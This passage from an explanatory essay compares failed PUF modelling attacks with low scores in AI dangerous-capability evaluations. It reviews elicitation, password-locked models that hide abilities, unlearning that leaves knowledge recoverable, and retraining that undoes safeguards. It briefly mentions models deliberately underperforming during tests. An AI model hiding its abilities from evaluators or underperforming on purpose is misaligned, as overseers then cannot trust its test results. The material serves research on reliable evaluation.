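The error makes a PUF look more predictable than it is, so a low score would still be reassuring. But Fei and colleagues conclude that more training data makes attacks stronger because the advantage grows with N, and some growth would appear even if the data were useless. With the thousands of CRPs that real attacks use, almost no two simulated devices would give identical responses, so there would be no groups to compare. Their published algorithm also omits the factor of ½ that appears in their equations, an omission that would double the reported advantage.

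Chance may also explain why extra XOR chains seemed to add little. After one CRP, the average response for k independent chains is the single-chain value raised to the power k. A value of 0.1 for one chain becomes 0.001 for three and 0.00001 for five. With a million simulated devices, chance alone produces an average distance from zero of about 0.001, so the simulation can't distinguish five chains from seven. Yet the published attacks that Fei and colleagues list needed far more CRPs for seven chains (2.4 to 20 million) than for four (30,000 to 80,000).

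The simulation needs a formula for each PUF design and a distribution for its delays, although the framework is described as independent of the PUF's architecture. Fei and colleagues assume that the delays are independent and follow a bell curve. But on real chips, asymmetries in the wiring can affect every device in the same way, so an attacker who had measured other chips of the same type could beat the calculated limit. For the configurable tristate PUF, the formula is also doubtful, because researchers have no exact model of the bistable ring.

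The method could still be useful for screening new designs with a few known CRPs. Designers should also run it on simulated random functions to see how much of the score is due to chance.

### The error of the best possible classifier

A similar idea applies when the same observation can have more than one cause. In website fingerprinting, someone who watches an encrypted connection tries to identify the website from the size and timing of the packets. If a defence makes different websites produce the same traffic, no classifier can always tell them apart. The lowest error rate any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error.

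*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) used estimates of this error to derive security bounds for fingerprinting defences. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin et al., 2019) applied the approach to information leaks from systems whose inner workings the evaluator doesn't know.

The estimates use the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new observation the label of the most similar recorded one. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that with unlimited data and two classes,

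nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2B(1 − B)

where B is the Bayes error. If the nearest-neighbour method is wrong 32% of the time, B must be at least 20%, so no other classifier can be right more than 80% of the time. One simple learner therefore yields a limit on all of them. The limit applies only to the features the evaluator recorded, and an attacker who also measured something else might do better.

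No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, from a limited amount of data for every possible system. This is known as a no-free-lunch result. Suppose two systems can each produce an enormous number of different observations. In the first, a coin toss permanently assigns each observation to one of two secrets, so a classifier with the correct assignments would never be wrong. In the second, a new coin toss decides the secret every time, so every classifier is wrong half the time. If no observation occurs twice in the evaluator's data, the data look the same for both systems. Since the Bayes error is 0% for the first and 50% for the second, any estimate must be off by at least 25 percentage points, on average, for at least one of them. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because another system could have even more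 possible observations.

Evaluators therefore have to assume something about the system, usually that similar observations tend to have the same cause. This may be reasonable for web traffic, but it fails for a device that outputs the parity of all its challenge bits, because two challenges that differ in one bit always give opposite responses.

The Bayes error is also the wrong measure of a PUF's security, which depends on how hard the device's rule is to find. The best possible classifier for a particular device is that rule, so the Bayes error is just the device's noise. If a reliable PUF had an estimated Bayes error near 50%, the estimate would be wrong.

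### Bounding the information in measurements

Side-channel researchers measure how many bits of information a recording contains, on average, about a byte of the key. This quantity, called mutual information, is 0 if the recordings are useless and 8 if each one reveals the whole byte. An attacker generally needs more recordings when the mutual information is smaller. *Leakage Certification Revisited* (Bronchain et al., 2019) shows how to bound it from above and below.

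The lower bound comes from an attack model. For a random key byte, one trains the model, tests it on new recordings, and calculates

perceived information = 8 + average of log₂(probability the model gave the correct byte)

A model that gives every byte a probability of 1/256 scores 0. An inaccurate model can only lose information, so with enough test recordings the score doesn't exceed the mutual information. If the score is 0.1 bits, the recordings contain at least that much information about the byte. If it is zero or negative, the recordings may be harmless or the model may be poor, as with other failed attacks.

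The evaluator calculates the upper bound by counting how often each possible measurement occurred with each key byte and treating these frequencies as the true probabilities. Chance differences between the frequencies look like information about the key, so the result is too high on average. The upper bound falls towards the true value with more data, and the lower bound rises if the model improves. If the two bounds are close, a better model would gain little, but if they are far apart, the evaluator needs more data or a better model.

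This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch result, because it relies on a limited number of possible measurements. An instrument with 8-bit resolution gives only 256 possible values at one moment, and an evaluator can observe each of them many times. A recording of 1,000 moments has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Almost every recording would be unique and seem to identify its key byte perfectly, so the upper bound would stay near 8 bits. Evaluators can get a useful upper bound for a few moments at a time, but that bound doesn't cover attacks that combine many moments, as attacks on masked devices often do.

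### A proven limit and a measured one

Differential privacy also provides limits from both sides, and its upper limit is a proof about an algorithm that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. It limits how well any membership inference attack can work. A training method is differentially private if, for every record and every set of possible results,

Pr[result with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result without it] + δ

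and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Here ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

Any attack divides the possible results into "member" and "non-member". The inequality therefore limits the attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ, regardless of the learner or computing power the attacker uses. The table shows the limits for δ = 0, with accuracy measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

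| ε | Highest possible accuracy | Highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

"Differentially private" means little unless the developer also gives ε and δ, because a guarantee with ε = 0.1 protects everyone well, while one with ε = 8 rules out almost nothing. What counts as a record also matters, because a guarantee for single photographs gives much weaker protection to a person who appears in a thousand of them.

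The same inequality turns an attack's success into a lower limit:

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

If an attack finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε is at least 4.4, assuming δ is negligible. The sample size limits how high a lower bound an attack can establish. Even if the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on each error rate, so the result supports a lower bound on ε of only about 5.8.

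In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues (2021) compared the proven and measured limits for the most common private training method. When they gave the attacker all the powers that the proof allows, the two limits matched. The proven limit therefore can't be lowered without extra assumptions about the attacker. With more realistic restrictions on the attacker, the attacks were much weaker, and the measured limit fell below the proven one. The proof may be too pessimistic about such attackers, or better attacks may exist. The failed attacks can't settle which, but the proof limits how much a better attack could achieve. If an attack produced a measured ε higher than the proven one, by more than chance could explain, the proof or the software would have to contain a mistake.

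## Low scores in tests of AI capabilities

AI developers and governments test models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, points out that important decisions about releasing models depend on these tests. A model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it an unhelpful prompt, no tools or too little computing time, and its developer may then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Similarly, a weak PUF can resist five learners that don't suit it.

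### How the two kinds of test correspond

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, further training or computing time. It has the same role as the learner in a modelling attack.

| Attack on a PUF | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|
| The device may have a pattern that an attacker could learn | The model may have an ability that a user could bring out |
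| Learner | Elicitation method |
| Number of CRPs and computing time | Tools, number of attempts and computing time |
| Accuracy at chance | Failed tasks, or answers no better than guesses |
| Positive control on a PUF known to be weak | The same test on a model known to have the ability |
| Informed attacker | Tester who can examine and retrain the model |

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it receives, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. The danger depends on which capabilities a model possesses, but testers can observe only those it exhibits. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may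 be an effective prompt that nobody has found.

The chance level depends on the task. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. On a task such as making a program crash, a random answer almost never works, so chance is close to zero. A model can therefore score zero on such a task whether it makes no progress or completes most of the steps and makes a mistake at the end.

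### Re-testing Meta's security benchmark

In April 2024, Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a collection of security tests for language models. In some of the tests, the model must find an input that exploits a flaw in a short program. The models did badly, and the paper concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published a re-test. They pointed out that Meta had given the model the whole program in the prompt and asked for a single answer, without letting it write out any reasoning. Human researchers instead form a guess, try it, look at the result and try again. Glazunov and Brand had built a system called Project Naptime that let models do the same. It gave them tools for reading code, doing calculations and watching the program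 run, and it automatically checked whether an answer worked.

The table shows average scores on one of the two re-tested groups of tasks, the group involving a common flaw called a buffer overflow. When a model makes several attempts at a task, its best score counts.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
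| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised this only to 0.20, and all the successes were partial. With Naptime, the model scored 0.71 in a single attempt. Repeating the poor test raised the score much less than improving it did, for the same reason that adding a sixth neural network to a panel of five helps little.

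The weaker models gained less. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can combine several tools without making a mistake, so a set-up that works well for one model may be a poor test of another. They also found that adding a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

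In the second group of tasks, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.16, but a more reliable way of detecting crashes doubled this to 0.32 with the same prompt. A re-test that raises a score needs checking as carefully as the original test. Naptime with 20 attempts reached 0.76, but the researchers then noticed that some tasks had an unintended and much easier solution. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. A single attempt with Naptime then scored 0.32, only slightly more than the 0.26 of a single attempt with the original prompt.

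Glazunov and Brand thought that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would affect the daily work of security researchers, partly because a researcher looking for real flaws isn't given a short program known to contain one. They did not conclude that the models of 2024 were dangerous, so Meta's conclusion about those models may have been correct, but a score of 0.05 was poor evidence for it. The progress came soon afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow security tasks.

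### Scores that rise with the budget

Computing time can affect a model's score as much as its tools do. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. Success rates across its security tasks rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who set the limit at 1 million would have recorded all of these as failures. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

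A larger budget doesn't always help. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, every model the institute tested on the medical benchmark HealthBench stopped improving within the standard budget. The institute found that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or late.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists possible explanations for a flat curve like this other than a limit to the models' medical ability. The models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, the automatic grader may have been unable to detect further improvement, or the set-up may not have suited the task. These resemble the explanations for a PUF attack that stays at chance. The researchers tried only one simple way of giving the models tools, and they call their results a conservative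 lower bound.

Tools can make an even larger difference. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas, using a fixed collection of evidence from before a cut-off date. On one family of tasks, accuracy was close to zero when models had to answer directly and about two-thirds when they could search the collection, which did not contain the answers. Someone who saw only the first score would probably have concluded that the models lacked this ability.

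### What published studies leave out

Readers can allow for weak elicitation only if a study describes it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often studies do so. They identified 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and used an AI model to extract what each paper had tested and how.

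Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave the date of the test. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Among full-text papers on such models, 21.2% stated whether this mode was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A paper may therefore report that "AI" fails at some medical task when the researchers tried one cheap model, without tools, a year or two before publication.

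The tested models were also usually weaker than the best available at the time. On a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers had to estimate the test date for most papers. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or papers that give dates may also be more careful in other ways.

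Several small shortcomings in a test can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, such as the choice of model, the prompt and the tools. If each independently preserves 95% of what the best choice would achieve, the test measures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the full capability. At 90% each, it measures 39%. In reality the aspects aren't independent, and a good choice in one can make up for a bad choice in another.

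The audit covered only how the tests were reported and did not repeat any of them, so it doesn't show how many published failures would become successes with a current model and better elicitation. Some surely would not, and a paper's conclusion may be right even if the paper omits its settings.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

To find out how reliable an elicitation method is, testers need models with a known ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Testers can check an attack on an image classifier in the same way, by planting a weakness in the classifier beforehand.

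The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. All the elicitation methods involved further training, either on worked examples or by trial and error with a reward for correct answers.

| Elicitation method | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Good examples of programs or mathematics | Nearly all of the hidden ability, and often most of it from a single example |
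| Good examples of multiple-choice answers | Most of it, but only with a few hundred examples |
| Good examples of code criticism | Much less than the password did |
| Examples from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own ability, but often far less than the hidden ability |
| Trial and error, from a fairly good start | Most of it for programs and code criticism |
| Trial and error, from a very poor start | Little or nothing |

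Training by trial and error can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes gives, so its success depends on the model's starting performance. One model showed so little ability in mathematics that it rarely found a correct solution, and training progressed slowly. A neural network trained to learn a parity has a similar problem, because training gives no signal that it is getting closer.

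The results with weaker examples are a concern for real tests because good examples of a task may not exist when a new model may be better at it than any person or earlier model. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after training it on examples from an earlier version of the model, and they say their findings weaken the conclusion one can draw from such a test.

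Training on examples from one subject usually unlocked the model's abilities in others, even when each subject had a different password. Testers may therefore not need examples of the exact ability they are worried about. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. The researchers added the password after the main training, and such late changes are often superficial. When they trained small models with a password from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. They had also trained the models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. A method that unlocks a password-locked model may still miss abilities hidden for other reasons, though one that fails is probably unreliable.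 The experiments also didn't test what a model could do with tools.

### Knowledge that unlearning left behind

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. They often check the result with a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced an unlearning method. The test's biology questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but aren't dangerous themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a successful unlearning method brings a model's score close to that.

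Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. Retraining the model on the forgotten facts can't distinguish the two, because the model might learn them again. They used facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of different historical events, and divided them into two groups. They retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the second group must come from knowledge that was still in the model.

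They tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, general knowledge and a version of the WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. For each, they calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Most of the information had been hidden, and a test without retraining would have missed it.

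The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one scores 52.8%, a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%. The original model is 35 points above that and the unlearned model is 27.8 points above it, so about 79% of the advantage over guessing has returned. A model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the conclusion here, but it would matter for a method with a recovery rate of 50%.

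Deeb and Roger also ran a control using the birth years of invented people, which a model could not have known. They retrained the model on one group of these facts and tested it on the other. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but this was the highest score from many settings, so some of the excess is probably luck. The retraining had taught the model little or nothing about the facts in the test.

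When the researchers taught a model these invented birth years and then made it unlearn them, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three methods. Recently learned facts seem to be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, so a developer who tests an unlearning method only on newly taught facts may overestimate how well it works.

A low recovery rate would not have proved that the information was gone. Deeb and Roger expect their method to fail if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, because revealing some facts would not help recover the others. They describe their test as more demanding than earlier ones.

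In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents related to these threats, and others on the full data as positive controls.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and the model trained on the full data reached only about 50%, so most of its score could have come from patterns in how the questions were written. The researchers therefore made two new versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that other language models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others, and the models trained on filtered data scored at chance.

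The 46% also makes scores near 25% on the original questions look less reassuring. A model that knew no biology could still use such clues to score well above 25%. If unlearning lowers the score to 25%, it may have disrupted how the model answers these questions, whether or not it also removed the model's knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on biology texts of the kind they had removed. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas retraining can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Stating the amount of retraining makes this claim much more useful than just saying that a model "lacks" the knowledge, because readers can compare that amount with what an attacker might do. The comparison is not entirely comforting, because the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors and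 many attackers could do more.

The claim also covers only how the models answer without outside information. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. None of the safeguards in the study, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with such passages.

### A trial with 153 novices

A model may know a lot about biology without being much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from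 its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI making it more than two and a half times as high.

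The interval is wide because almost nobody succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or had no effect, then by Bayes' rule a non-significant result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against a doubling than non-significance alone, because the group with AI did marginally worse, but two more successes in that group would have reversed the order.

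Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all the tasks combined and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

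Elicitation was a problem here too, because the novices had to do it themselves after four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind might not have helped. Novices might have got more help from AI with better training, newer models, or tools built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

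*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer effect on biology tasks done on a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies may differ because practical skill is a real obstacle that AI did little to remove in 2025, or because the laboratory trial was too hard and too small to detect the help that AI gave. The trial's null result is consistent with both explanations.

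### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

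The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's rules on elicitation. Companies that sign the code must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. Examples include changing the model's computing time, tools or prompts, and training it further. A test that asks each question once, without tools, would probably not meet this standard for a model that customers will use with tools.

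The rule about matching potential misusers ties the test to a threat model, much as the Common Criteria tie a certificate to a level of attack potential. It leaves developers to decide who the misusers are and what resources they have. A company that considers only amateurs can stop testing much earlier than one that considers a well-funded laboratory.

The institute also compared what eight developers reported about models released in 2025. The practices it found include flexible token limits in security tests and, in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, giving a model five attempts and counting a success on any of them. These details let readers judge a low score, just as the number of CRPs lets them judge a failed modelling attack.

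Companies' general safety policies are often less specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analysing and evaluating risks was 17%. The scores measure what the policies promise, so a company's tests may be better or worse than its score suggests.

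### Where the comparison breaks down

Training a learner on a PUF's responses leaves the device unchanged, but further training changes an AI model and can teach it the ability that the testers were looking for. Success after heavy retraining may therefore show only that the model could learn the ability. Deeb and Roger solve this problem for factual knowledge by using independent facts, but they point out that their approach doesn't work for skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

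A model that refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus also scores as low as one that doesn't know the answer, but a user who got around the refusal would get very different results from the two. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures separately what a model knows, how well it resists persuasion, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Among 12 commercial models, some with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. *FUSE* also separates the model's refusals from requests that the filters around it silently dropped. Dropped requests are as uninformative about a model's abilities as undelivered attacks are about an agent's security. Unlike an ordinary PUF, a model may also underperform deliberately during a test.

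Testers of AI capabilities also have a less precise question to answer. A verifier can check whether an attacker can predict a PUF's responses well enough to pass as the device. Nobody can safely check whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, so testers rely on substitutes such as multiple-choice questions and harmless laboratory work. A high score on these substitutes may overstate the danger, as the novice trial suggests, and a low score may miss it.

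Testers of AI models have one advantage over the designer of a new kind of PUF, because they can often try the same tasks on people or on other models. If experts can solve a task with the same tools, the task is at least possible. The PUF designer may have no comparable device that anyone has ever broken.

### Can testers ever rule an ability out?

If a critic can dismiss every low score by imagining a better prompt, a larger budget or a better tool, no test result could count in favour of releasing a model. Herley's argument about security claims would then apply in full. Developers might reasonably ask why they should pay for expensive tests that can only count against release. Elicitation without limits would also make safe models look dangerous, since enough training can teach almost any capable model almost anything.

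One answer is to limit what counts as elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. Prompting the model to act as a professional translator is a fair test of whether it has the ability, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't, because that supplies the ability. The limit depends on the purpose of the test, though. If every user will have a dictionary, the test should measure how well the model translates with one.

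Testers can also compare what people can do with and without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that depends on a search tool to find dangerous information may offer little extra help, because a person could use the tool directly. Hong and colleagues made this comparison in their trial by giving both groups internet access. Testers then need to show only that the model adds little to what is already available, not that it has no relevant ability.

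A claim can also state the test's budget, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Others can check a claim such as "This model did not solve the task in 20 attempts of 10 million tokens each, with these tools" and extend it with further tests. The claim is more convincing if success rates stopped rising well before the budget ran out, and if the same elicitation recovered most of the abilities that researchers had planted in similar models. If it recovered nine out of ten, and real hidden abilities were as easy to find as planted ones, a failure would divide the odds that the model has the ability by ten. Real ones may well be harder to find, which would make the true factor smaller. The rule of three doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for bad luck but not for poor elicitation.

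The size of the budget should depend on whether the developer can still control the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repeat the test when better tools appear, and restrict the model if the score rises. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so its test budget has to cover whatever attackers will be able to spend for as long as anyone uses the model.
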